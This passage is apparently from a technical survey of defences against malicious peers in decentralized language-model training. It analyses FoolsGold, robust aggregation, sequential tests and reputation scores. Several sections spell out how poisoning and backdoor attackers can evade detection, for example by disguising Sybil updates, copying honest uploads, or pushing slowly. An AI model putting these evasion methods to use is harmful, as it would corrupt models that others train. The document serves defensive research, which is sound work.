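1. It adds up all the updates that each peer has sent so far, which gives peer $r$ the history $A_r = \sum_t \Delta_r^{(t)}$. A shared aim accumulates in this sum, while random noise partly cancels.
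2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{rj}$ of every pair of histories. It counts only the parameters that matter most to the model's output, or gives them more weight, and judges this by the size of the weights in the output layer. Peer $r$'s highest similarity to anyone else is $v_r$.
3. It corrects the scores of peers that resemble a Sybil by accident, a step called pardoning. If $v_j > v_r$, it multiplies $c_{rj}$ by $v_r/v_j$.
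4. It gives each peer the score $\alpha_r = 1 - \max_j c_{rj}$ and divides all scores by the largest, so that at least one peer has a score of 1.
5. It turns the scores into weights with a logit function, which pushes middling values towards the extremes, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

$$w_r = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_r}{1-\alpha_r} + 0.5\right)$$

The validator multiplies each update by its peer's weight, which acts as a separate learning rate for that peer. The experiments use $\kappa = 1$, so a peer with a score above 0.62 gets full weight and one with a score below 0.38 gets none.

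Suppose the update histories of two Sybils have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Honest peer A holds data on the subject under attack, and its similarity to each Sybil is 0.5. Honest peers B and C have a similarity of 0 to both Sybils. Among the honest peers, the similarity is 0.1 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.1 for B and C.

| Peer | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Score after rescaling | Weight |
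|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Each Sybil | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

Without pardoning, A would have a score of 0.56 and a weight of only 0.72. The logit function matters when there are many Sybils, because if each kept a weight of 0.05, 990 of them would count for about as much as 50 honest peers.

### What the experiments found

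In a later paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh tested FoolsGold on four datasets: MNIST, VGGFace2 (photographs of ten people), KDDCup99 (records of network traffic, some of it from intrusions) and Amazon Reviews (1,500 product reviews). Each honest peer held one class of data. The attacks came from a single peer, groups of five, several groups at once or, on MNIST, 990 Sybils against ten honest peers. FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks, including the one with 990 Sybils, and accuracy stayed high.

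The 99% result comes from a model with fewer than 8,000 parameters, and all 990 Sybils carried out the same attack without trying to look different. These main tests ran without the weighting by important parameters and without the summed history, so FoolsGold used only the current round's updates. Fung and colleagues tested the history separately, on five MNIST Sybils whose updates were especially noisy because they used batches of one image and mixed in honest data. The attack succeeded only when FoolsGold ran without the history.

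Peers sent a single gradient per round in almost all the tests. On MNIST, Fung and colleagues also let peers train for several steps between exchanges and found a negligible difference.

The experiments on data distribution are the most relevant to language-model training. Ten honest peers faced five Sybils that relabelled one class as another. Fung and colleagues varied the share of each peer's data that came from a common pool, from none (every peer has its own class) to all (every peer has a uniform sample). They set this share separately for honest peers and Sybils, giving 25 combinations on each of two datasets. According to the paper, the attack never succeeded more than 1% of the time, although its chart has one VGGFace2 combination at 1.2%. Even when all the data came from the common pool, random batches made honest peers' updates differ, while the Sybils' false labels gave their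 updates a common pattern.

But this chart shows only how often the attack succeeds. If all honest peers have the same kind of data, the validator can wrongly discard several of them without the attack succeeding more often, and the model may lose little accuracy. The run would still lose those peers' work, which is the reason to include them in a language-model run.

Two other tests do show false accusations. On KDDCup99, FoolsGold penalized an honest peer as if it were colluding with a lone attacker. In the 2018 paper, a lone attacker on MNIST tried to plant a backdoor that made the model classify any image with a white pixel in one corner as a 7. The backdoor never worked, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model became poor at recognising real 7s. FoolsGold had presumably reduced the weight of the honest peer with the 7s because its updates resembled the attacker's.

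Later studies report mixed results for FoolsGold. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) reports that FoolsGold and a related method, CONTRA, tend to penalize honest updates that are similar, which substantially reduces model performance. *FedSecurity* (2023), a benchmark for federated learning that includes language models, reports that FoolsGold may slightly improve accuracy under low-impact attacks. In *ATR-Bench* (2025), accuracy with FoolsGold ranged from near chance to above 97%, depending on the test.

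Jebreel and colleagues propose comparing only the parameters that feed the output neurons for the true label and the attacker's false one. Honest peers raise the model's confidence in the true label and attackers lower it, so their updates to these parameters conflict, and a validator can separate the two groups. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. But a backdoor's trigger rarely occurs in honest peers' text, so the conflict this method relies on would be missing.

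### The lone attacker

Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold cannot stop a single attacker, because no other peer sends similar updates. They suggest combining it with Multi-Krum, and on MNIST the combination stopped five Sybils and a lone attacker at the same time, which neither method managed alone. The lone attacker in that test sent the full change towards its goal in a single update. A slow attacker would send updates of normal size, and Multi-Krum does badly against those.

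FoolsGold can make a lone attacker stronger. Suppose the update histories of ten honest peers have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.7, and an attacker's history has a cosine similarity of 0 with each of them. The attacker's score is 1 and each honest peer's is 0.3, so FoolsGold gives the honest peers no weight and only the attacker's update changes the model.

*More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), a study of backdoors in federated graph neural networks (models that learn from networks of linked items), fits this calculation. With one malicious peer, the attack succeeded significantly more often under FoolsGold in every model, and one model lost more than 20% of its test accuracy. The study attributes the accuracy loss to the low weights FoolsGold gave honest peers. An honest newcomer with unusual data could cause the same failure, because FoolsGold gives more weight to the peer whose updates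 are least like the others'.

### Sybils that avoid looking alike

Attackers who know the test can make their updates differ. Fung and colleagues describe two Sybils with the same malicious update $a$ that send $a + \zeta$ and $a - \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is an irrelevant change. The changes cancel when the validator adds the updates, so the harm stays the same. If $\zeta$ is orthogonal to $a$ and equally long, the two updates have a cosine similarity of 0. If the Sybils use the same $\zeta$ in every round, their update histories also have a cosine similarity of 0, so comparing more rounds doesn't help.

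This attack succeeded on MNIST when FoolsGold compared all parameters. It failed when FoolsGold compared less than the top 10% of parameters by importance, because the attackers had hidden $\zeta$ in parameters for the black background of the images. When FoolsGold compared only 1%, honest peers also appeared to collude and accuracy fell. A language model has no obvious equivalent to these background parameters. FoolsGold also compares only the output layer, so an attacker could train that layer honestly and put a backdoor in the others.

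Disguise does cost the attacker something if the validator limits the length of updates. If $k$ Sybils send updates of length 1 with pairwise cosine $c$, their sum can be no longer than

$$\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}$$

Five identical Sybil updates of length 1 add up to a combined update of length 5. If the Sybils have to keep their pairwise cosine similarity at 0.1, the combined length is at most 2.6. For a large number $k$ of Sybils with pairwise cosine $c$, the limit is close to $k\sqrt{c}$, which still grows in proportion to their number. If one honest peer resembles nobody, FoolsGold gives full weight to peers with a cosine of up to about 0.38. Then 990 Sybils with a cosine of 0.37 could produce a combined update of length about 600, against ten honest peers. FoolsGold's protection against 99% Sybils therefore holds only if the Sybils don't disguise themselves.

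Fung and colleagues found another way to evade the test. Sybils can compute the similarity of their own updates and send harmful ones only while it is below a chosen limit. In a test with two MNIST Sybils, FoolsGold detected them whenever this limit was above 0.27. With a limit of 0.01 they escaped, but the attacker then needed at least ten Sybils for every honest peer that held the class under attack. A backdoor with a rare trigger may face no honest peer with opposing data, so an attacker using this method would probably need far fewer Sybils.

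The FoolsGold paper assumes that attackers can't see individual honest updates, but in runs with public storage they can. If a malicious peer copies an honest peer's upload in every round, the two have a cosine similarity of 1, and FoolsGold removes both. An attacker who controls five of fifteen peers could get five of the ten honest peers removed this way, though it would lose all five of its own. A validator should therefore find out which of two matching peers copied the other before it penalizes either.

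### Honest peers in language-model training

FoolsGold is safest when honest peers have very different data and no two share a speciality. Peers in a language-model run often draw text from one collection, and long rounds average away some of the noise that distinguishes their updates. High similarity alone is harmless because step 4 of the method rescales the scores. If every pair of peers has a cosine similarity of 0.9, every peer scores 0.1 and gets full weight after rescaling.

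Small differences between highly similar peers can make an honest pair lose all its weight. Suppose most honest peers have a highest similarity of 0.90, but for one pair it is 0.97. Their scores, one minus that similarity, are 0.10 and 0.03. These are rescaled to 1 and 0.3, and the pair gets no weight. With the same gap at lower similarity, 0.17 against 0.10, the pair would keep full weight. The more alike honest updates are, the less extra similarity it takes for a pair to be treated as colluding.

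It is uncertain how similar honest peers' updates are in practice. Streaming DiLoCo reports an average cosine similarity between honest peers' pseudo-gradients of about 0.1 early in training, close to 0 for most of the run and about -0.1 at the end. Larger models had lower values. FoolsGold would not penalize such peers in a single round. Pseudo-gradients were significantly more similar in the first transformer layer than in the others at every model size, so a validator that compares layers separately would need a different baseline for each.

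Summing updates over rounds can raise these values. If each round's shared progress pointed the same way, a cosine of 0.1 in one round would become 0.53 between histories of ten rounds and 0.92 between histories of 100. At that level, one unusual peer would be enough to make FoolsGold remove all the other peers' weight. The real rise is probably smaller because training changes direction. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) measured the similarity between peers' updates in single rounds, for models of up to 1 billion parameters and groups of 2 to 16 honest peers. Repeating this measurement on summed histories would show how far the similarity rises, and adding a few Sybils would test FoolsGold's premise directly.

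### How few rounds can the history rest on?

The MNIST experiment with the summed history had 3,000 rounds, while DiLoCo's main experiment had 128. A simple calculation gives an idea of the number that FoolsGold needs. Suppose honest updates have length 1, and two Sybils do honest work but both add the same sideways push of length $d$ in every round. Suppose also that the noise is independent between peers, and that the shared progress of different rounds points in unrelated directions. After $n$ rounds, the Sybils' score is $1/(1+nd^2)$, and with $\kappa = 1$ their weight is

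$$w = 0.5 - \ln(n d^2)$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The similarity of honest peers drops out of the formula because of the rescaling.

| Push as a share of an honest update's length | Rounds until the Sybils' weight starts to fall | Rounds until it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 19 |
| 10% | 61 | 165 |
| 5% | 243 | 660 |
| 1% | about 6,100 | about 16,500 |

Two Sybils with a push of 10% would still have a quarter of their weight at the end of a 128-round run. Over the roughly 1,500 rounds of an average Covenant-72B peer, the test could fully exclude a pair with a push of more than 3.3%. An attacker can also delay exclusion by starting honestly. If the pair with the 10% push first works honestly for 100 rounds, its weight reaches zero after 235 rounds of pushing instead of 165.

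Long rounds don't weaken the evidence as long as noise makes up most of an update. If a Sybil adds a push of length $b$ per step over a run of $N$ steps, and $m$ and $S^2$ are the shared progress and noise variance per step from earlier, then

$$n d^2 = \frac{b^2 N}{m^2 H + S^2}$$

Once shared progress makes up most of an update, doubling $H$ roughly halves this quantity.

The result is much worse for the validator if the shared progress always points the same way, because honest histories then grow alike almost as fast as Sybil histories. If the cosine similarity between honest updates is 0.1 in a single round, a Sybil pair whose push is less than about 25% of an update's length would never lose any weight, however long the run. Real training lies somewhere between these cases.

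The same table applies to honest peers that differ from the rest in the same way. Two peers that both train on code, and whose updates therefore share a lean of 10%, would lose all their weight after 165 rounds. FoolsGold cannot distinguish them from Sybils because it detects only that their updates lean the same way. Redistributing the text among peers every round would remove this lean.

Histories also take up space. One running sum for a 72-billion-parameter model occupies about 290 gigabytes at four bytes per value, so sums for 70 peers would need about 20 terabytes. A validator could instead store 10,000 secret random combinations of each update's values, which would estimate the cosine to within about 0.01. Fung and colleagues also suggest randomness, because an attacker who doesn't know which parts of an update the validator compares will find it harder to disguise Sybils. A Sybil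 that leaves and rejoins under a new name starts with an empty history, so the protection also depends on the price of a new identity.

### Similarity tests on compressed updates

When peers send only their largest values, the positions of those values are evidence too. In the DeMo setting described earlier, each peer keeps 16 of the 4,096 values in a chunk. Two peers that chose positions at random would share 0.4% of them on average, while an exact copy would share all of them. Because peers choose their largest values instead, their overlap depends on how similar their full updates are. The table gives the overlap for values that follow a normal distribution.

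| Cosine of the full updates | Positions in common |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 46% |
| Exact copy | 100% |

Real updates probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which could raise the figures for honest peers, and error feedback changes them too. But the gap between honest work and an exact copy is wide enough to tell them apart in a single round. Detecting copies is useful in paid runs. Learn Bittensor, an unsigned guide to a network that pays peers for work such as training, describes lazy peers that copy others' pseudo-gradients.

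A copier can lower its overlap with any one peer by copying from many. If it takes a fifteenth of its positions from each of 15 other peers, it shares only about 7% with any one of them, as an honest peer might. The validator should therefore also count how many of a peer's positions appear in anyone else's upload. This copier's positions all do, compared with fewer than 10% for an honest peer among 15 others with a cosine of 0.1. A copier that replaces most of the stolen positions with random ones would pass this test, but most of its message would then be useless. The trial loss might expose it, and Gauntlet separately checks whether each peer trained on its own assigned data.

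Position overlap is much weaker evidence of shared malice. Sybils that train on different batches with a common push don't produce copies. If they spread the push over many parameters, it will hardly change which values are largest. The push would show up in the overlap only if they concentrated it in a few positions and sent those positions in every round.

The test also depends on how peers compress their updates. In *SCAPE*, a method for training language models with very sparse messages, workers agree on which positions to send, so even honest messages overlap completely and the validator has to compare values instead. Shared positions make that comparison easier, because cosine similarity drops when workers choose positions separately.

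When peers choose separately which values to send, summing each peer's updates over time recovers some of the lost similarity. SparseLoCo can leave out 97% to 99% of the values, so a peer sends each entry once every 33 to 100 rounds on average. Before then, the histories consist mostly of missing entries. A validator of compressed updates would therefore need dozens of rounds, on top of those in the earlier table, before the cosine between two histories was very informative. A Sybil pair with a strong push could do its damage in that time.

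## How many rounds does it take to identify a slow attacker?

A validator that keeps no record of which peer sent what can't identify a slow attacker, however long the run lasts. With records, the number of rounds it needs scales with the inverse square of the attacker's push per round. If that push equals the spread among honest peers' updates, identification takes about 9 rounds. A push a quarter that size takes about 144, more than the 128 rounds of DiLoCo's main experiment.

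### Why the validator has to remember

A validator with one round of data can't always tell rare honest updates from malicious ones. More rounds help only if the validator records which peer sent each update. Suppose each of 100 peers sends a single number per round. In one run, all the peers are honest, and each sends 10 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. In another run, 90 honest peers always send 0 and ten attackers always send 10. If the validator doesn't record who sent each number, the two runs look similar however long they last, with about ten 10s per round. If it does, it can soon tell them apart, because an honest peer in the first run has a one-in-ten-billion chance of sending ten 10s in a row.

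Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this, their Theorem II. It covers every aggregation rule whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the peers' updates within each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan are all of this kind. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the expected loss after $t$ rounds exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

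$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta$ is the malicious fraction of peers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest peer's gradient, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. The formula can be derived for a simple bowl-shaped loss, where a constant bias $g$ in the averaged gradient moves the point where training settles by $g/\mu$ and so raises the loss by $g^2/2\mu$. Attackers can hide a bias of about $\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma$, which is 0.95 in the example above. Long rounds lower this floor but don't remove it.

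The theorem requires that the number of peers $n$ satisfy $\delta n \ge 4(1+\log t)$ and that the same peers be malicious throughout. With natural logarithms, the first condition means at least 24 malicious peers for a run of 128 rounds and 39 for a run of 6,200. Both numbers exceed the average number of peers per round in any run described earlier. The first condition is probably needed because a few attackers can't imitate the rounds in which unusually many honest peers happen to send large values. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a run with eight or 20 peers, but the attack behind it still works at that scale. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 25 peers, five of them malicious, every robust rule without memory that they tried lost a significant amount of accuracy.

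The second condition matters because the floor applies to every rule, with or without memory, if the set of malicious peers can change from round to round. Records help only while attackers can't easily change identity, which the next section discusses.

### Smoothing each peer's updates

Karimireddy and colleagues add memory by having each peer send a running average of its gradients, which they call worker momentum:

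$$m_r^{(t)} = (1-\beta)\,g_r^{(t)} + \beta\, m_r^{(t-1)}$$

Once the average has settled, it increases the ratio of a constant push to the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)}$, which is 4.4 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 14 for $\beta = 0.99$. A push of a quarter of a spread is then equivalent to 1.1 or 3.5 spreads, respectively. With $\beta = 0.99$, however, the average is still settling after 128 rounds, and the push has reached only 2.7 spreads, about the same as the 2.8 from a plain sum over all the rounds.

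DiLoCo's outer momentum doesn't help in this way, because the system applies it after averaging, when the peers' contributions are already mixed. In honest training, the order makes no difference as long as the same peers take part in every round, because the average of the peers' separate momenta equals the momentum of their average. A validator could therefore keep one momentum for each peer, apply a robust rule to these, and drop the outer momentum, without asking peers to send anything new.

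The rule that Karimireddy and colleagues pair with worker momentum is centered clipping. It limits how far each peer's vector can be from a center $v$, which is the previous round's result:

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(m_r - v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_r - v\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the previous result was 10, the radius $\tau$ is 3, and four peers send 9, 11, 12 and 50. These differ from the previous result by -1, 1, 2 and 40, and clipping reduces the last difference to 3. Adding the average of the clipped differences to 10 gives a new result of 11.25, while a plain average of the four values would be 20.5. The validator can repeat this step, but doing it once was often enough in the experiments.

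With worker momentum, any rule that meets the paper's definition of robustness has an error that shrinks as training goes on. After $T$ rounds, the average squared gradient is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

so there is no permanent floor as in Theorem II. The guarantee for centered clipping itself is much weaker in practice. It covers only malicious fractions up to 10%, and one attacker among eight peers is already 12.5%. Its constant is also very large. At 10%, the guarantee permits an error of 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues note that they didn't try to optimize these constants.

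The tests gave better results than the guarantee suggests. On CIFAR-10, with 25 peers and attackers using four different strategies, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centered clipping did best in almost all cases. Even against the attack that hides inside the honest spread, it performed nearly as well as training without attackers. The peers trained for 100 epochs with batches of 32 images, which is roughly 6,000 exchanges if an epoch is one joint pass through the data, far more than in a DiLoCo run.

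The center may also be less useful after long rounds, because it helps only if consecutive rounds move the model in similar directions. In Streaming DiLoCo, honest pseudo-gradients had a cosine similarity close to 0 for most of the run, which suggests that one round's average may predict the next one poorly. Centered clipping would then do little more than ordinary clipping by length. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that gets around centered clipping by using the shared momentum to place the attack, which cut the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 33%.

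### Adding up each peer's deviations

Momentum gradually reduces the weight of old rounds. The validator can instead add up all the gradients that each peer has sent, as in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018). It then picks a typical sum, one that lies close to more than half of the others, and permanently removes any peer whose sum is too far from it. It also uses a second running total to check whether a peer's gradients line up suspiciously with the path the model has taken from its starting point.

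The limit on accumulated deviation can grow with the square root of the number of rounds, as honest deviations do. If the limit is $c\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds and the attacker pushes by $d$ per round, the total push crosses the limit after $c^2/d^2$ rounds, so halving the push quadruples the number of rounds needed to identify the attacker.

The price of a guarantee is a very generous limit. If no honest gradient is ever more than $V$ away from the true one, the limit for $R$ peers, $T$ rounds and a failure probability $p$ is

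$$4V\sqrt{T\ln(16RT/p)}$$

With eight peers, 128 rounds and $p = 1\%$, the limit on accumulated deviation is 171$V$, where $V$ is the most an honest peer ever deviates in one round. A peer that deviated by $V$ in the same direction every round would reach only 128$V$ by the end. The run would need about 240 rounds before the test could remove such a peer. With 17 peers and 6,200 rounds, the limit is about 1,370$V$, and a peer can deviate by 22% of $V$ every round without crossing it. A validator with few rounds would have to measure how much honest peers' deviations vary and set a tighter limit, which gives up the guarantee.

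Alistarh and colleagues proved their result only for convex losses. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) ran the earlier algorithm on an image network and found a simple attack that made it remove most of the honest peers, diverge, or end with a very poor model. Their method, SafeguardSGD, keeps two sums for each peer, one over a short window and one over a long window. They proved that it works for non-convex losses. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of rounds it needs scales with $\delta^2 + 1/n$. One attacker among eight peers raises that quantity by 12.5%, so a run that can sum over enough rounds loses little speed.

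The experiment used CIFAR-10 and ten peers, four of them malicious. Training with only the honest gradients reached 91.7% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy under three of the attacks.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD, two windows | Best of the memoryless rules tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden within the honest spread (0.3 standard deviations) | 91.8% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| Reversed gradients at 0.6 strength, designed to stay under the limit | 89.3% | 74.5% |

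The hidden attack shifts every parameter by 0.3 standard deviations each round. The accumulated shift becomes larger than the accumulated honest noise after about $1/0.3^2 \approx 11$ rounds, so a validator with memory catches it easily. SafeguardSGD identified none of the four attackers using the weakened reversal, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. At a strength of 0.7, it began to catch some of them, and the accuracy loss disappeared.

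SafeguardSGD's limits came from running the task on an honest peer beforehand, and its windows were one and six passes through the training data. A language-model run over fresh text may never complete one pass, so its organizers would have to define the windows in rounds and find another way to set the limits.

Karimireddy and colleagues object that the proofs for these methods assume honest noise never exceeds a fixed bound, which excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply that a weaker condition would do. Karimireddy and colleagues also consider permanently removing suspects a high-risk decision. Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the validator readmit everyone at the end of each long window, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this is sensitive to how the organizers set it up.

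Resetting a validator's running sum lets an attacker drift further. A validator that sums over a run of $T$ rounds limits the attacker's total drift to a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. If it resets every $W$ rounds, the attacker gets a new allowance each time, and the limit grows by a factor of $\sqrt{T/W}$. Resetting every 32 rounds in a run of 128 doubles this limit. However, resetting less often makes a wrongly accused peer wait longer to return, and in a short run it may never return.

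### Wald's sequential test

Unlike these methods, a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s directly shows how many rounds a verdict takes. It checks the evidence after every round and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide either way.

Suppose the validator gives each peer a score $x_t$ in each round, for example how far its update moves the model in a suspicious direction. It scales the scores so that honest ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A malicious peer's scores have the same spread but a mean of $d$. If the scores are normal and independent from round to round, the validator adds up

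$$S_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(d\,x_t - \frac{d^2}{2}\right)$$

$S_n$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the scores are for a malicious peer than for an honest one. With $d = 0.5$ and scores of 0.9, -0.3 and 1.2, the sum goes to 0.33, 0.05 and 0.53, which is no evidence to speak of. If $a$ is the accepted probability of accusing an honest peer and $b$ that of clearing a malicious one, the validator

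- accuses the peer when $S_n \ge \ln\frac{1-b}{a}$,
- clears it when $S_n \le \ln\frac{b}{1-a}$, and
- otherwise waits for another round.

With both error rates at 1%, the limits are 4.6 and -4.6. A malicious peer's sum rises by $d^2/2$ per round on average, so the test takes about $9/d^2$ rounds. A test with a fixed number of rounds would need $21.6/d^2$ for the same error rates.

If a validator tests 20 honest peers and has a 1% chance of falsely accusing each one, it has about an 18% chance of accusing at least one of them. To keep the chance of any false accusation at 1%, it has to lower $a$ to 0.05% for each peer. This raises the upper limit to 7.6 and the average time to about $15/d^2$ rounds.

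| Push per round, in honest spreads ($d$) | Rounds, one peer | Rounds, 20 peers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 144 | 240 |

These figures are averages, and individual cases vary a lot. At $d = 0.25$, the standard deviation is about 90 rounds. The validator also has to estimate the honest mean from the other peers, and with only seven of them, the extra noise adds about 14% to each figure.

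In a run of 128 rounds, the average time to identify an attacker exceeds the length of the run if the push $d$ is below 0.27 spreads with one peer, or 0.34 with 20 peers. For a Covenant-72B peer with 1,500 accepted updates, these thresholds fall to 0.08 and 0.10. But $d$ depends on $H$, as described earlier. If honest peers differ only by chance, the constant bias of 2% of the noise per step from the earlier example takes about 22,500 steps to identify, or 45 rounds at $H = 500$.

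Slower attackers do more harm before the validator identifies them. The validator needs $9/d^2$ rounds to identify an attacker who pushes by $d$ spreads per round, so the total push by then is $d \times 9/d^2 = 9/d$ spreads. This is 9 spreads for a push of one spread per round and 36 for a quarter of a spread. An attacker who knows the length of the run can choose the largest push that will probably escape identification. Over 128 rounds, this push adds up to about 34 spreads, which averaging divides by the number of peers.

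The validator has to choose $d$ before it knows how hard anyone is pushing, and it is safer to guess too low than too high. If it designs the test for 0.5 and the real push is 0.2, the sum falls on average, and the test usually clears the attacker. If it designs the test for 0.25 and the real push is 1, it still catches the attacker, but after about 21 rounds instead of 9.

Lasting differences between honest peers change the numbers more than any of this. If some honest peers have scores that are always 0.25 too high, a test designed to catch a shift of 0.25 flags them as reliably as it flags attackers. The validator can treat shifts of up to 0.25 as honest and test for shifts of 0.5, but it then has to detect a gap of only 0.25, which takes 144 rounds instead of 36. This test also can't identify an attacker who pushes by less than 0.25, however many rounds it runs.

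### What to add up

Wald's test works on a single score. A validator that doesn't know the direction of the push has to compute that score from the length of the whole update. It can measure the length of each update and add up the results, or add up the updates and measure the length of the sum, and the choice makes a great difference.

In a model with a billion parameters, a push of 100 honest spreads per round, measured as in the earlier section on tests of size, raises the squared length of the peer's deviation by only 0.22 standard deviations in one round. Wald's test on the lengths therefore takes about 180 rounds. If the validator instead adds up the deviations themselves, the push builds up in the same direction while the noise partly cancels. The excess in the squared length of the sum, measured in standard deviations, grows in proportion to the number of rounds and reaches three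 after about 14.

This advantage depends on honest updates having almost exactly the same length. If peers' noise levels differ persistently by 1%, the validator needs about 6,000 rounds instead of 14. It could measure each peer's usual noise level and correct for it, but that takes rounds too, and a malicious peer can influence the measurement of its own noise. A validator that has some idea of the drift's direction, for example from a suspected backdoor, doesn't have this problem.

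### A peer that turns malicious midway

Wald's test stops once it clears a peer, and an attacker can work honestly until then. Continuing the sum after that doesn't solve the problem. With $d = 0.5$, an honest peer's sum falls by 0.125 per round, so after 100 honest rounds it is at about -12.5. If the peer then starts pushing, the sum takes about another 100 rounds to get back to zero.

The usual remedy is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s for monitoring industrial production. It uses the same increments but never lets the sum fall below zero:

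$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + d\,x_t - \frac{d^2}{2}\right)$$

The validator accuses the peer when $G_t$ reaches a limit $h$. Good behaviour earns no credit, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting to attack. However, the test never clears anyone, and each new round could bring a false accusation. Under a standard approximation, an honest peer sets off a false alarm every $2(e^h - h - 1)/d^2$ rounds on average, and the validator detects a push about $2(h - 1 + e^{-h})/d^2$ rounds after it starts.

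With 20 peers, 128 rounds and a 1% chance of any false accusation, the detection delay is about 22 rounds for a push of one spread per round, 75 for half a spread and 256 for a quarter. A run of 6,200 rounds needs a higher limit, which raises the first two delays to about 29 and 106 rounds. The longer run still has a large advantage because far more rounds remain after the delay. If a peer turns malicious halfway through a run of 128 rounds, the validator will on average catch it before the end only if the peer pushes by more than about 0.55 spreads per round.

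If a peer pushes by $d$ in fewer than half of the rounds and works honestly in the others, the honest rounds outweigh the evidence against it, so its CUSUM statistic falls on average and the validator will rarely accuse it. The validator can also run a second test designed for a smaller push, but this causes more false alarms or longer delays.

### Detectors that check consistency

Some detectors look for peers whose behaviour doesn't fit their own past. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, predict each peer's next gradient from its last one:

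$$\hat g_r^{(t)} = g_r^{(t-1)} + \hat H^{(t)}\left(\theta^{(t)} - \theta^{(t-1)}\right)$$

The validator uses the previous ten rounds to compute a matrix $\hat H^{(t)}$, which estimates how the gradient changes as the model moves, and uses it to predict what each peer will send. A peer's suspicion score is the distance between this prediction and what the peer sent, relative to the other peers' distances and averaged over ten rounds. If the scores fall into more than one cluster, the validator splits the peers into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training from the beginning.

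When FLDetector and the attacks both started at round 50, it identified the malicious peers at about round 60. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three image datasets with 100 to 300 peers, 28% of them malicious, in runs of 1,000 or 2,000 rounds. They waited until round 50 to switch it on because the first few dozen rounds can be unstable.

The detector's accuracy depended on the aggregation rule and the attack. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, it missed no attackers and flagged at most 20% of the honest peers. On CIFAR-10, against the attack that keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, it flagged 15% of the honest peers and missed 7% of the attackers when the validator aggregated by the median. With plain averaging, it flagged 14% of the honest peers and missed 36% of the attackers. An attack can succeed even if the detector misses only a few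 attackers. In one MNIST test with plain averaging, 11% of the attackers went undetected, and their backdoor, which they strengthened by enlarging their updates 100 times, still worked 99.6% of the time after the other attackers were removed.

The method misses a slow, constant push. If a peer adds the same vector to its honest gradient in every round, the vector appears in both the prediction and the new update, so it cancels when the validator subtracts one from the other. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who deliberately reduced their distance from the prediction. These attackers were harder to detect but did less damage, though the test started from an attack with enlarged updates, not a constant push. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only attackers who reverse their gradients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes an attack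 that keeps the same direction across rounds, a consistency that earlier attacks had neglected.

The prediction also depends on each peer computing one gradient per round on the same data each time. Peers in a language-model run take many steps on new text every round, so even an honest peer's next update would be hard to predict from its last. Restarting after an alarm also discards completed training, which at round 60 of DiLoCo's main experiment would be 30,000 inner steps, nearly half of the run.

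Gupta et al. (2022), in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, also use the history of peers' gradients and report that their detector works with up to 47.5% malicious peers. This result is weak evidence for how it would perform in a run with one patient attacker among eight or 20 peers, where the size of the push and the number of rounds matter more than the number of attackers.

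## How can a reputation system judge a peer from few observations?

With few rounds, a reputation score identifies only crude misbehaviour, because a score that changes fast enough to expose an attacker within ten rounds also drops for honest peers who are merely unlucky. The validator can detect much more by recomputing a random sample of the peers' rounds, which gives it a few strong observations instead of many weak ones.

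### How a score starts and moves

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a score for online marketplaces that also works for training rounds. The validator counts a peer's good rounds $r$ and bad rounds $s$ and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The extra 1 and 2 express the prior, the validator's belief before it has any evidence. Under this prior, every success rate is equally likely, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. Three good rounds raise the score to 0.80 and 20 good rounds to 0.95.

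Seven good rounds and one bad one also give 0.80, but they are stronger evidence than three good rounds. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, which also gives the uncertainty. The chance that the peer's true success rate is below one half is 6% after three good rounds and 2% after seven good rounds and one bad one.

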